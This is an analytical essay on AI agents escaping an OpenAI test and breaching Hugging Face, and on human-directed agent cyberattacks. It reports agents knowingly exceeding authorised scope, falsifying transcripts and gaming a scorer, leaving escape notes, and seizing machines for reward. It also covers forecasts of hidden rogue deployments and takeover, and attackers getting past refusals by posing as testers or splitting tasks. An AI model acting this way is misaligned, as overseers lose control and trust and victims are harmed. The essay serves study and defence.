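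OpenAI's full report in August made some of these critics harsher. In IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), Williams points out that the security team knew its agents were exploiting the software store but did not add enough monitoring to catch them doing it again. Williams calls this "nothing short of negligence".

This account of how the agents got out is convincing. It is less convincing as evidence that familiar remedies will contain future agents, because OpenAI had just tried some. When it rebuilt the store in early July, it withdrew the common password, blocked the routes that agents had exploited and restricted what they could ask the store to fetch. Less than two days after the new store came online, agents reached the internet through it again, using a different, previously unknown flaw.

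A sceptic can fairly answer that these were patches, and that OpenAI needed proper isolation. Joshua Saxe, a security entrepreneur who previously worked on AI and cybersecurity at Meta, says in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* that the company should probably have found a way to "air gap" the test, meaning physically disconnect it from other networks. An air gap does not depend on finding every software flaw first, but it is much less convenient for agents that need to install software.

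Axios reports that other researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents improve. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, says in Live Science's *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face* that models get harder to contain as they get better at exploiting flaws, which is the skill the tests measure. Jingxuan He, one of the researchers behind ExploitGym, wants formal proof that a model cannot break out of its test, which is far more than ordinary security practice requires.

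The people who call the attack ordinary also disagree about whether anyone could have prevented it. Khlaaf thinks OpenAI could have. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes nearly the opposite position. It draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in 1984, after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, that some systems are so complex that even flawless management cannot prevent every accident. The essay concludes that society should welcome accidents it can study, as it did the Morris Worm, which led to the first computer emergency response team. This view of the July attack is calm, but it implies that there will be more accidents like it.

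### Whether the agents "went rogue"

Some experts mainly object to the word "rogue". Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that the agent had done what OpenAI asked, though it cheated to do so. Oli Buckley of Loughborough University, speaking to Live Science, compared the agent to a dog sent to fetch a ball while the garden gate is open. If the easiest ball to find is in the park down the road, the dog will go there, and nobody would say it had gone rogue. The social scientist Hannes Cools, quoted in Governance Intelligence, stresses that people chose to switch off the safeguards and says the AI "followed specific instructions".

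The computer scientist Cal Newport goes further and argues that nothing fundamentally surprising happened. ExploitGym exists to measure hacking, so Newport thinks an agent that gets around network restrictions and breaks into servers is doing what its makers built it to do, and that the real problem was OpenAI's sloppiness. Newport was writing in July, when the public accounts still described a single attacker, and imagined one program carrying out one odd plan. The argument is harder to apply to hundreds of agents that divided up the work on a message board nobody had given them.

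These critics are right that nobody has found an agent with a grudge or a wish to do damage, but the agents did not simply follow instructions. Wijk and colleagues found that the instructions clearly permitted only one way of attacking the target. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," so it had recognised the limit, unlike the dog in Buckley's analogy, which has no idea that the park is off limits. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" is a fair word if it means behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, rather than the model's own malicious goals.

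The lack of malice is not very reassuring. Mogull stresses how ordinary the attack was, but also calls it a textbook failure of alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers intend. A more capable model pursues its objective more effectively, so it finds more of the gaps between what people asked for and what they wanted. Mogull adds that the reduced safeguards do not excuse the result or mean that it cannot happen again. Justin Cappos, a computer science professor featured in NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong*, likewise says that models will pursue a goal by any available means unless their developers train them not to. Cappos thinks competition gives companies little incentive to impose safety controls on their own.

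### How unusual the conditions were

In using the word "outlier", OpenAI claims that these conditions rarely occur together. Dubach rightly says that nobody can tell from one unusual test how often agents will behave like this. That is a reason not to assume the attack was either typical or exceptional. Cloud Security Alliance notes that other companies, including Anthropic and Meta, have since disclosed escapes of their own.

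The impossible tasks are probably the least unusual of the conditions. OpenAI admits that it cannot ensure every training task is solvable, because its training runs are so large and its systems sometimes fail. In one case, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular time on a simulated social media site, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent searched its environment, found that its browser had administrator powers, used them to take full control of the machine and changed the time. It received a reward for this. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the internal research model.

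Agents meet the same kind of obstacle outside the laboratory. People ask for things that depend on a missing file, a dead link or a permission nobody has granted, often without realising it. A good assistant would report the problem and stop, but the training that OpenAI describes sometimes rewarded agents for getting around it. Customers' agents do at least have the production safeguards, and OpenAI's follow-up tests are most relevant to those agents.

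Those safeguards offer much less protection against deliberate attackers, who can run models without them. Dean Ball, OpenAI's vice-president of strategic futures, finds this prospect more troubling than the July attack. The Foundation for American Innovation quotes him as expecting malicious actors to deploy swarms intentionally, with "many optimizations and affordances" that OpenAI's agents lacked. His prediction doesn't undermine the explanation of what went wrong in July, but a fix at OpenAI would not help against such swarms.

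Saxe calls OpenAI's running of tests without safeguards "totally normal" and says the field has worked this way for years. OpenAI says that research work, including training, often lacks the safeguards it puts around its products. Newport cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had received warnings of a "breakaway hacking incident" and that the attack did not surprise its staff. Reuters, quoted in Platformer, reported that one agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, explaining how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints. Reuters could not establish whether the notes were connected to the July attack.

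Routine testing also limits how well production safeguards can prevent another accident of this kind. A company has to test a new model with the classifiers off before it knows how dangerous the model is. During the test, the company must rely on the sandbox and on monitoring, both of which failed in July.

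## The case that the next swarm could hide

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR on how people might lose control of advanced AI, found the July attack far more serious than she had first expected. She had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately and gone looking for answers. She argued in an essay at the end of August, and then at length on the Dwarkesh Podcast, that a somewhat more capable swarm could establish itself inside an AI company and stay there unnoticed. If so, securing one test environment would not be enough, because the next swarm might never reveal itself by breaking into someone else's website.

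### From cheating to a rogue deployment

Cotra first compares the attack with the cheating that researchers had described publicly six months earlier. Typically, a single agent writing software would find the tests meant to check its work and edit them so that they all passed, which takes minutes. The most ambitious case METR had described lasted a few hours. A model accidentally crashed part of the service that supplied its tasks, then tried several ways of hacking into METR to restore it. The July agents kept their projects going for five days, and Cotra thinks they were willing to start projects that might take weeks to succeed.

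She sees a jump in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness. She also thinks it significant that the agents sought resources with no particular use in mind. For example, they worked hard to get a better internet connection, partly because it might help the group in some way. Safety researchers call this instrumental convergence, meaning that almost any goal gives a system some reason to acquire access, information and computing power.

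The agents deceived mainly by falsifying their transcripts. An agent called GSTX found a way to insert a hidden command before the one shown in its transcript. More than a dozen agents improved the method until they could replace part of the software that processed their commands, so the recorded command could be unrelated to the one that ran. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts with falsified entries, all of them easy to spot. In one, the agent appears to tell the computer to print a word and then pause, but the computer immediately returns the text "SPOOFTEST". The agents also tried to rewrite the record of their earlier actions, but the investigators did not see them succeed.

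Cotra argues that another jump of this size could motivate agents to try very hard to maintain a rogue deployment, meaning agents that run inside a company's computers without its knowledge or control. The July agents had a practical reason to want one, since their budgets were fixed and their riskier experiments needed volunteers. Agents that could start new, unmonitored agents could have them work only on cheating. Cotra and the other investigators think the swarm lacked the permissions to do this in the days they studied. She says that if any agent had found an easy way, it would probably have posted it on the message board. So far, the argument assumes only that the agents want help with a test, not that they want power over people.

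The foothold might consist of 100 to 10,000 agents, using a share of the company's computers too small to attract attention. AI companies produce new models every few weeks. The rogue agents could send each new model instructions for joining them or, with deeper access, tamper with its training data to make it loyal to them. They would also interfere with the systems meant to detect them. The company, hurrying to beat its competitors, would be handing more of its research and operations to AI. In time the swarm could control how the company developed its next models. If governments and armed forces depended on those models by then, the swarm might also be able to seize power outside the company.

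The idea that later models might join has a small precedent. Cotra reads OpenAI's report as indicating that agents running on a different model found the earlier agents' messages and, by 19 July, had loaded altered target programs into the test, which the earlier agents had tried and failed to do. Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026) describes this as a handover to two later generations of agents. "Handover" may be too strong, because finding and using a predecessor's notes is very different from being recruited to a cause.

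### Hiding from a scorer and hiding from people

The July agents tried hard to deceive the automatic scorer, but they hardly considered people in their reasoning. The most serious attempts to deceive humans that the investigators found were comparable to the disguised change that one agent proposed to Hugging Face's code.

Cotra regards this indifference to people as one of the most comforting facts about the attack, but also as "pretty fragile". The same models serve as chatbots that advise users about their mothers, so they can reason well about people when something prompts them to. The agents planned around an automatic check because they had read about one. METR, by contrast, has people read transcripts for signs of cheating. Cotra thinks that if the agents had read that humans would check their work, they would probably have planned around the humans just as elaborately. They might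 have read the staff's internal messages to see whether anyone had noticed them, limited their traffic, and tampered with the logs that security teams use. She doubts that any of this is harder than what they did.

Nobody has tested this. Researchers could run the same agents on the same impossible tasks and tell some of them that a person will read the transcript, but OpenAI has closed off the internal research model even to outside investigators. Cotra thinks closing it off was a mistake because it prevents tests like this.

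Cotra's argument is also weaker because a single careless agent can expose a secret, whereas the agents could fail dozens of times to fool the scorer and still try again. In July, many agents ignored the group's rules or acted before anyone could object. Cotra points out that they did take turns when too many of them crowded into one route into Hugging Face, and keeping traffic down would be a similar problem. That seems plausible for a few dozen agents, but much less so for 700 that are all free to join and leave.

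Cotra has other reasons to expect later swarms to hide better. Companies may start including human judgement in the rewards they train agents on, which would give agents more reason to consider what people notice. Agents may also shift their reasoning from English to a model's internal numerical states, which people cannot read. And a swarm that stays inside its own company leaves no outside victim to raise the alarm. The July attack came to light because the agents broke into another company, which she thinks they had little need to do. She therefore thinks more dangerous events may follow without ever being as clear.

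### The two forecasts

Cotra wrote in the August essay that, compared with the reward hacks of six months earlier, the attack "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". In the takeover she had in mind, agents first take over the AI company.

Cotra wrote that the most advanced agents "will likely be capable of establishing" a covert and persistent rogue deployment "in six months", or by about the end of February 2027. On the podcast she added that this might already be possible, and that the forecast assumed no dramatic improvement in companies' security.

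On 30 August she expanded the essay in response to questions. In the fuller version, the six months applies only to the rogue deployment, and she set no date for anything after it. Some readers had combined the two statements and thought she was predicting a takeover within six months.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* gives a baseline for Cotra's forecast. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and described how they monitored those models. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially in the coming months, and tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026. Since METR already thought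 agents could plausibly start a rogue deployment, Cotra's forecast is mainly about whether they could keep one going.

The baseline has two weaknesses. Any of the four companies could have withdrawn silently before approving the release of its information, so a company with alarming results could easily have avoided disclosing them. The forecast is also not independent of the baseline, because Wiblin, who interviews researchers for 80,000 Hours, says Cotra led the METR study with Hjalmar Wijk, another of the three July investigators.

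After the attack on Hugging Face, agents inside OpenAI also gained access that they did not keep. Between 13 and 19 July, according to passages of OpenAI's report read out on the Dwarkesh Podcast, they used a series of exploits to gain full administrative access to a research cluster that supported the company's virtual machines. Their noisy activity alerted the security team, which soon shut them down. Cotra does not know what they could have done with the cluster had they been quieter. She knew of this episode when she made her forecast, so it is one of her reasons for the forecast and cannot also be used to test it.

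Newer evidence is mixed. In October, Rein (2026) wrote in METR's *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that current AI systems still seem relatively bad at concealing misbehaviour from human reviewers, and that recent incidents left plenty of evidence. In December, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that its pre-release tests indicate a weakening of several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor. Both findings can be true, since agents can be poor at hiding and still be getting better at it. Neither settles whether an agent could now keep a foothold in a well-defended company. Cotra predicted that agents would be able to stay hidden, so her prediction will not be refuted if no company has found a rogue deployment by the end of February, because agents may not have tried or may have gone undetected.

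### Other people's reasons

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who did most of the transcript analysis in the July investigation, has a similar worry about oversight. His main conclusion is that nobody has a good way to understand what a swarm is doing or what it is trying to achieve. The AI models that helped with the analysis were not reliable, even though they were about as capable as the agents they were studying. He thinks agents' ability to pursue large, unwanted goals is growing faster than models' ability to help people oversee those agents.

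Greenblatt also lists four things that made the July attack easier to understand than later ones are likely to be. The agents reasoned in ordinary language. There were fewer of them than there will be in future, when teams of agents may run whole companies. They were not generally much more capable than humans. The investigators had no strong reason to think that the models helping them would sabotage the work. Only the last of these concerns loyalty, so losing the other three would make oversight harder even if no agent tried to hide.

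In *Import AI 471*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) worries that AI systems may be both better than humans at working together and much faster. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) expects larger swarms and stresses that the July agents were not helpers started by one parent program.

Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, had told Greenblatt in an earlier interview that a conspiracy among AI systems would collapse as soon as one of them reported it. He withdrew that objection after reading the two August reports. He now thinks he underestimated how alike the agents are. In his view, copies of one model given nearly the same instructions tend to make the same decision, so there may be no dissenter to report the rest. He suggests that a mix of independently trained models would be more likely to include a dissenter.

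### Objections and replies

Cotra's figure of "more than 50%" is best read as an impression that agents' behaviour changed more in half a year than it would still have to change for them to take over a company. It is not a measurement, because nobody has defined a distance between editing a test file and taking over a company. Going from one agent to 1,200 is a huge increase, but gaining control over how a company builds its models is a different kind of change.

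This impression rests on a single interval and two unlike cases. The earlier cheats involved lone agents, while the July incident involved tens of thousands. Most of the July attackers ran on a model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and cooperative, so some of the jump resulted from OpenAI's choice rather than a trend that will continue by itself. This is only partly reassuring, because companies want agents that keep trying when a task is hard and will probably keep making that choice.

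Agents would also have to want to set up a rogue deployment, not just be able to. No transcript has shown an agent trying to outlive its test or take control of OpenAI. The agents' loyalty to the group was limited too. Agent 49903, which invented the scheme for making the scorer report on itself, agreed to test a new cheat at the end of its run but then backed out, reasoning that the swarm already had a good enough one. A swarm would need steadier commitment to last through several generations of models. Attacks also dropped sharply under OpenAI's production set-up, which is another reason to doubt that the motive is fixed.

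Cotra replies that a weak motive would be enough, because extra unmonitored agents are useful for almost any large task. Once a deployment existed, something like natural selection would act on it, and the groups and habits that helped it continue would last. A swarm could therefore come to protect itself without having set out to. This is the most speculative part of the argument, because nobody has watched a swarm for nearly long enough to see this happen.

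Some critics reject all talk of motives. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures important issues. Newport (2026), in *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?*, says that an agent swarm is "probably better described as a prompt management strategy", in which one program splits a job into pieces and gives each piece fresh instructions. In a note added on 1 September, Newport said that this described the standard swarms in coding tools and that the July swarm was not one of them.

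Cotra defends the language of goals with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", under which it is reasonable to say a system wants things if doing so helps to predict its behaviour. People already talk this way about chickens and Microsoft. She accepts that agents' wants may be as unlike ours as an ant's. Her forecasts use "want" only in this predictive sense, so the dispute over the word barely weakens them.

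The later steps of the scenario are easier to doubt. A few thousand hidden agents in a data centre do not command an army, and Cotra's forecasts leave open how they would gain control of one. She answers that people will hand over the means voluntarily, as companies and then governments come to rely on AI. That depends on years of decisions that a swarm would not control. Both she and Patel are unsure how soon AI will do most AI research, and Patel thinks this may not get fully under way until the 2030s. Cotra concedes that a slower pace would give people more chances to notice a hidden swarm, though she doubts that twice the time would guarantee that they did.

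The probability of a takeover depends heavily on the odds of each step. Suppose agents must establish a deployment, evade detection, win over later models, gain control of the company's research, and then gain power outside it. If each step has a 50% chance once the previous ones have happened, the probability of all five is about 3%. At 80% each, it is about 33%. Cotra gives no probabilities for the later steps, and the evidence from July bears mostly on the early ones. A rogue deployment that never got past the early steps could still do serious damage, for instance by corrupting the training of the company's next models.

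Finally, a company can switch its machines off. Something stopped most of the July swarm at once on 12 July, and OpenAI's security team cut off the agents that took over its research cluster a week later. In a more recent case that Rein links to, OpenAI's monitoring flagged an agent within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the company stopped the run two and a half hours after that.

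To switch off a rogue deployment, a company must know it exists and find all of it. Hugging Face found that the intruders had built what it called a "self-respawning fleet" across 11 machines. Deleting individual programs would not have stopped the fleet, so the company wiped and rebuilt one of its core clusters. An AI company would have a harder task, because the unwanted agents would be mixed in with thousands that its staff had started on purpose. Turning everything off would work, but few companies would accept the disruption on suspicion alone.

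Agents might also set up copies outside the company, either by stealing their own model's files or by giving instructions to a freely downloadable model. Switching off the company's machines would not stop those copies. Cotra still worries more about a foothold inside the company, which has far more computing power and makes the next models.

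## The case that human attackers with swarms are the nearer danger

Cotra's scenario requires agents that want a foothold inside a company and can keep it hidden for months. When a criminal gang or an intelligence service runs a swarm, people supply the motive, and the agents don't need any loyalty to one another beyond finishing the job. On this view, the July attack mattered mainly because it showed what anyone with similar agents can now attempt on purpose.

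The danger from human attackers depends mainly on their access to such agents. Attackers have to pay for their own computing, and the best commercial models come with filters against hacking, which OpenAI had switched off for the July test. People who think human attackers are the nearer danger reply that computing has become cheap and that a simple lie often gets past the filters.

### OpenAI's prediction

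OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* makes the forecast most plainly, predicting that attackers "will refine and distill offensive agent collectives", deliberately aim them at organisations, and carry out more sophisticated attacks than the one in July.

Defenders have usually assumed that a skilled intrusion is directed throughout by a person, who takes one step after another and is limited by how much one person can keep track of. Agents can carry on across many tasks, build on each other's discoveries and try several routes at once. They may therefore find a way in by combining weaknesses that would each look minor if checked separately, such as a loose permission on one system and a stray password on another. OpenAI doesn't claim that agents fundamentally change how intrusions work, and it still recommends familiar defences like limiting permissions.

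Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, had said much the same at the Black Hat conference in early August. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) quotes him as expecting attackers to "intentionally deploy, optimize, weaponize, and use offensive agent collectives" in the near future. Later that month, more than 100 companies, including Anthropic and Google, signed an open letter warning of a "limited window" to prepare for far more widespread and sophisticated AI-powered attacks, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

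The forecast is plausible partly because the July swarm wasted so much effort on a check that didn't exist and a target it had picked on a hunch. An attacker who knows what to steal could give the agents a better target and a clearer goal.

But OpenAI gives no date for "near-term" and no measure of sophistication, so nobody can later check whether the prediction was right. The company also sells AI, which gives it a commercial interest in urging organisations to adopt more AI for defence. The forecast could still be right, but that interest makes the record of what attackers have actually done more useful than the forecast.

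### The espionage campaign of 2025

That record begins before the July attack, with Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations worldwide and succeeded in a handful of cases. A summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack*, lists large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies among the targets.

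The operators got Claude to cooperate by posing as a security firm testing its clients' defences. Claude then did 80 to 90% of the work. People chose the targets and approved the riskier steps, such as moving from scanning a network to breaking into it, or deciding which data to take.

That percentage is Anthropic's estimate of how the labour was divided, and it is weak evidence of whose contribution mattered most. Picking 30 organisations to spy on may take very little time, but it determines the purpose of the campaign.

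Claude also slowed the operation down by overstating its findings and sometimes inventing them. For instance, it reported logins that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic described as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. If a person has to verify every claimed success, the agents can't run much faster than that person can read.

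### Smaller operations in 2026

Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a Chinese-speaking attacker who used the names knaithe and KnYuan. The attacker ran the Chinese model DeepSeek inside Hermes, an open-source program for running agents, and sent it instructions over the messaging app Telegram. The agent looked up vulnerable systems on FOFA, a search engine for devices connected to the internet. It then found tools to exploit them and started attacks without anyone approving each one.

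According to *AI-Agent Cyberattacks*, a summary by the software distributor Softprom, the agent went after about 460 targets and mostly failed. The campaign's confirmed results were data stolen from three Citrix network devices and the ability to run commands on 11 systems that used Marimo, a programming tool. Together, these systems were about 3% of the targets. Unit 42 attributes these results to exploitation the attacker carried out by hand, so the agent's own success rate was probably lower.

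Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* describes another attacker, who did better despite having little skill. This attacker preferred to type vague orders such as "recon this" and leave Claude to work out the rest. When the agent did not readily comply, the attacker usually claimed to be doing authorised security testing or research. The agent found weak points in the victims' systems, wrote programs to exploit them and copied out data and credentials. For each successful break-in, Claude also drafted a report estimating how many dollars the attacker could make from it.

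eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says* draws a different lesson from a case that the security firm Gambit investigated. The hackers used Cursor, an AI coding tool. The article concludes that the near-term threat is experienced criminals who use agents to skip slow manual steps, rather than agents that replace the criminals.

These two cases do not really conflict, because an unskilled attacker gains abilities from an agent, while an experienced one mostly gains time. If agents mainly save time, the same criminals will attack more often, but if agents mainly supply skill, people who could never have broken into a company will start doing so, and there are many more of them than there are experienced attackers.

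Suspected state hackers have also kept experimenting with AI. Deepwatch, a security company, describes a campaign in which suspected Chinese state-sponsored operators used DeepSeek to reason about the attack and Anthropic's Claude Code to carry out commands. They targeted government systems, supply chains and financial infrastructure in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan. Splitting the work this way may make refusals less likely, because the model running the commands gets less information about the attack's overall purpose.

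A separate reconstruction by the company Dream, summarised by Softprom, describes an attack on Taiwan from 1 to 4 July in which up to eight sub-agents worked through twelve "attack waves" and extracted information from a government portal. The attack ended four days before OpenAI's agents started the message board that led to the Hugging Face incident, so the attackers could not have learned the method from OpenAI's accident. People were already directing groups of agents at targets on a small scale, and OpenAI's swarm at most showed them how much further the idea could go.

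*The Agentic AI threat cluster*, by the security company Tenable, counts seven incidents between November 2025 and August 2026. One involved JADEPUFFER, an attacker that got in through a platform for building AI workflows and then moved on to extortion over a database. The total is a poor guide to how common human-directed attacks are, because it also includes incidents in which AI systems escaped containment.

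### One campaign, more than 1,200 shops

The largest well-documented case came to light because attackers left their control panels open on the internet. In September 2026 Gambit reported that the attacker in a criminal campaign against online marketplaces had used several programs for running AI agents, including one called Cairn. Researchers at NorForge, a security company, then searched for Cairn panels that anyone could open without a password. The resulting report, *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026), identifies more than 20 panels as probably malicious.

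Cairn is a general problem-solving tool that legitimate security testers also use. A user creates a "project" with a starting point and a goal, such as a shop's web address and control of its server. The agents then alternate between "facts" (what they have discovered) and "intents" (what they have decided to try next). They post every fact to a blackboard that all the project's agents can read, and a person can add hints there. In one project, against a major US online retailer, the agents reached their goal by planting a web shell, a small program that lets an intruder run commands through the victim's website.

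Fourteen of the panels appeared to belong to the same Chinese-language operation, which had set up more than 1,100 attack projects. Snorre thinks the operation wanted lasting access to shops and their payment systems so that it could make money from them later. Even the preparation looked automated. In a typical task, the agents were told that the shops on the list were real, that each had traffic of between 200,000 and 1.5 million, and that a browser-control program had already confirmed that they accepted orders.

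The agents did almost all the work, while a person largely chose what kind of target to attack and supplied new projects. According to *Hackare lät AI-agenter bryta sig in hos över 100 bolag* (Colliander, 2026), a Swedish article based on Reuters reporting, the campaign began on 25 September. By mid-October, the agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 sites, mostly shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan, and had got into more than 100.

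That is about 50 sites a day, with roughly one success in every twelve attempts. Dupré reports, also from Reuters, that a successful break-in took the agents about 23 hours and cost about $50 in model use. The operator broke into 100 sites in just over three weeks by running many projects at once, whereas a single team of agents attacking them one after another at that pace would have needed more than three months.

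One person may have run all 14 panels, as press accounts say, but the evidence from the panels doesn't establish that. Snorre's evidence links the panels to one another through their language, targets and instructions, and the report refers to the operators both as an "actor" and as a "group".

The damage is also uncertain. The farm machinery maker Deere told Reuters it had found no indication that anyone accessed sensitive information. SharkNinja, which makes household appliances, said the affected site held no sensitive data, and the engine maker Cummins was still investigating a report about a site run by an outside supplier. Companies have good reasons to play down a breach, but a web shop can easily be separate from a manufacturer's most important systems. Another Cairn user whom NorForge observed did steal credit card information.

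Fagerland told Reuters that the agents' techniques were sophisticated and not the work of a "script kiddie", an amateur who runs other people's tools without understanding them. But judging by the campaign as a whole, the operator, who left the dashboard without a password, may not have needed to understand the techniques, because the agents supplied them.

### Attack frameworks

Cairn is an agentic framework, a type of software that gives agents their tools, stores what they find, splits up the work and starts new agents when needed. Security testers build these frameworks to look for weaknesses with the system owner's permission, but attackers can run the same software without permission.

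Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), published on 30 October, warns of intrusions in which attackers used ARTEX and similar frameworks. The report, written with Google's incident response business, Mandiant, describes the intrusions as highly automated and running at "machine speed". Two other Google reports suggest that attackers reached this point quickly. In September, the group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) found that the more advanced attackers were only beginning to move from asking a chatbot for help to giving agents whole sequences of work. By mid-November, the group was describing a growing move to autonomous multi-agent frameworks, in a report whose title said such activity had crossed "a significant threshold".

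*AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that a framework turned software flaws into working attacks by itself, against real victims. State-backed groups and criminals were both adopting such tools, and they used the multi-agent ones to get through the stages of an intrusion faster.

Other companies have seen parts of the same change. Trend Micro's *2026 H1 APT Report* lists lateral movement by agents among the notable techniques of the first half of the year. Fetterman cites separate Trend research, on attacks against Japan, as evidence that these frameworks can scale up to many agents, and expects some of the July swarm's behavior to carry over to the frameworks. Their agents also need somewhere to store results, may label their work in ways that show how they divided it, and tend to act in bursts, with pauses while the model reasons.

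Security companies sell protection against the things they warn about, and "crossed a threshold" is a judgement rather than a count. Still, Google bases its view on misuse of both its own Gemini models and other companies' tools, so it does not depend on one victim or one careless attacker.

Frameworks are still only part of what attackers do with AI. In September Cisco Talos, the research group Fetterman writes for, sorted the activity it had observed into writing malicious software, scaling up criminal campaigns and searching for software flaws. Within each category, sophistication varied widely with how much the attacker already knew. This is some evidence that AI does not make all attackers equally dangerous.

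### David Kennedy's 14-minute attack

The most alarming case has the weakest evidence. In November 2026 David Kennedy, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency, told CNN that he was responding to a live breach at an unnamed customer. Bureau of AI's *AI agent swarm reportedly bypassed MFA* gives the fullest summary of his account.

According to Kennedy, AI agents probed the company's systems and used valid credentials. They got past two-factor authentication, the extra check after a password, through a flaw in how the company's application handled it. They stole a substantial amount of data and then launched ransomware, which encrypted the entire file system. The attack took 14 minutes, and the company noticed only hours later.

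Nobody has independently verified the account, as International Business Times UK's *Living on Borrowed Time* (2026) also notes. The company's name, the flaw and the full extent of the theft are not public. International Business Times UK refers to a swarm of more than 30 agents, but Bureau of AI refers to more than 30 *types* of agent, which could mean a far larger number.

Kennedy has relevant experience and apparently had direct access to the victim's systems, so his account should be taken seriously. But investigators often revise their story in the first days of a response, as Hugging Face did with its single attacker. A fixed script can also encrypt files very quickly without AI. Logs showing that the intruders changed their approach when something failed, or shared what they found, would help distinguish a swarm from a script.

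The 14 minutes may also leave out a large part of the attack. The agents had working credentials, which someone had to steal, buy or guess. If the attackers had also found the two-factor flaw in advance, the final run would be fast because the agents already had a way in. By comparison, the Cairn agents started with little more than a web address and needed 23 hours for each success.

If the account is broadly right, the attack is the clearest example here of a human-directed swarm doing severe damage to a company. It would also show why speed matters, because a security team that takes an hour to investigate an alarm would have been too late even if the alarm had sounded immediately.

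### Swarms, or many agents working separately

Press coverage calls most of these attacks swarms, but few resemble what happened in July. One person can run a thousand agents that try a thousand points of entry but share no information, so none can use what another finds.

The difference is easy to see in Cairn because its design is public. Agents working on one shop coordinate through a shared blackboard, but that blackboard exists only inside that project. If they discover a way past the shop's login page, the agents attacking the next shop will not see it on their own blackboard. The operator could pass the discovery on by hand, as a hint, or write it into later tasks. The campaign was therefore closer to 1,100 small teams with one operator than to a single swarm. In July, by contrast, an exploit that one agent posted could reach hundreds of others working on different tasks.

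The other cases mostly involve small groups of agents. The Taiwan attack used at most eight sub-agents. In the 2025 espionage campaign, the operators ran groups of Claude instances in a structure they had designed, with some instances directing others. The attacker who breached 14 companies mainly gave orders to one agent at a time. Knaithe's attack involved automation more than coordination, with an agent working through a long list.

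There is an economic reason to expect this pattern. Fetterman repeats an example from Noam Brown of OpenAI, in which four agents solve a problem in half the time one would take. This doubles the cost, since four agents are each running for half as long. A criminal who wants access to any 100 shops out of 1,200 has no reason to pay double to finish each one sooner. It is cheaper to give every shop its own small team and wait.

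Coordination is worth the extra effort when the target is hard or time is short. A spy who needs to get into one particular ministry cannot move on to an easier target. A ransomware gang wants to finish before anyone responds, which is one reason what Kennedy describes, if the account is accurate, would suit a true swarm better than the Cairn campaign did.

Most of the documented cases support only part of OpenAI's forecast. They show that attackers will hand most of the work to agents and use them against real companies. They are much weaker evidence that attackers have refined the kind of large collective that broke into Hugging Face. Google's findings on multi-agent frameworks come closest to showing that.

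### Whether these attacks did more harm than ordinary ones

Criminals were stealing card details from online shops, and states were spying on technology companies, long before either had AI agents. So an attack that used agents does not by itself show that agents make things worse.

*When the attacker is an AI agent*, by the security company Sophos, argues that it makes surprisingly little difference whether an intruder is a human or an AI. Sophos finds that the same signals give away both, and that stolen credentials are equally useful to both. The difference is speed. Sophos still does not think defenders can relax. It also found an attacker using a dozen agents to test ways of evading the software that watches for intruders on a company's computers. The agents produced nearly 80 modules covering more than 70 techniques. No victim would see this use of agents, and its effect would show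 up later, in attacks that an investigator might well regard as ordinary.

With one exception, the confirmed harm to individual victims is unremarkable. The espionage campaign got into a handful of organisations, and Knaithe's campaign reached 14 systems. The companies that have spoken about the Cairn attacks report little or no loss of sensitive data. The July agents were not trying to do damage, yet they got deeper into Hugging Face than the Cairn agents are publicly known to have got into any of their victims. The exception is Kennedy's customer, whose files were encrypted and data stolen. Ransomware gangs have done the same to companies for years, though they have usually taken longer.

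Agents can increase total harm a great deal by increasing the number of victims, even if no single attack is worse than before. Suppose access to a small shop is worth $300 to a criminal, and breaking in would take a skilled person two days. Few people with that skill would bother. If agents can do it for $50, every such shop becomes worth attacking, including thousands that were previously safe because they weren't worth a skilled person's time. The real value of access to a shop is unknown, but the $50 in the Cairn case is low enough that the argument does not depend much on the exact figure.

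The losses may also grow beyond those visible in October, because the Cairn operators seem to have wanted access that they could use or sell later. But NorForge's investigation gave some of the victims a chance to remove the intruders first, which would make that access worthless.

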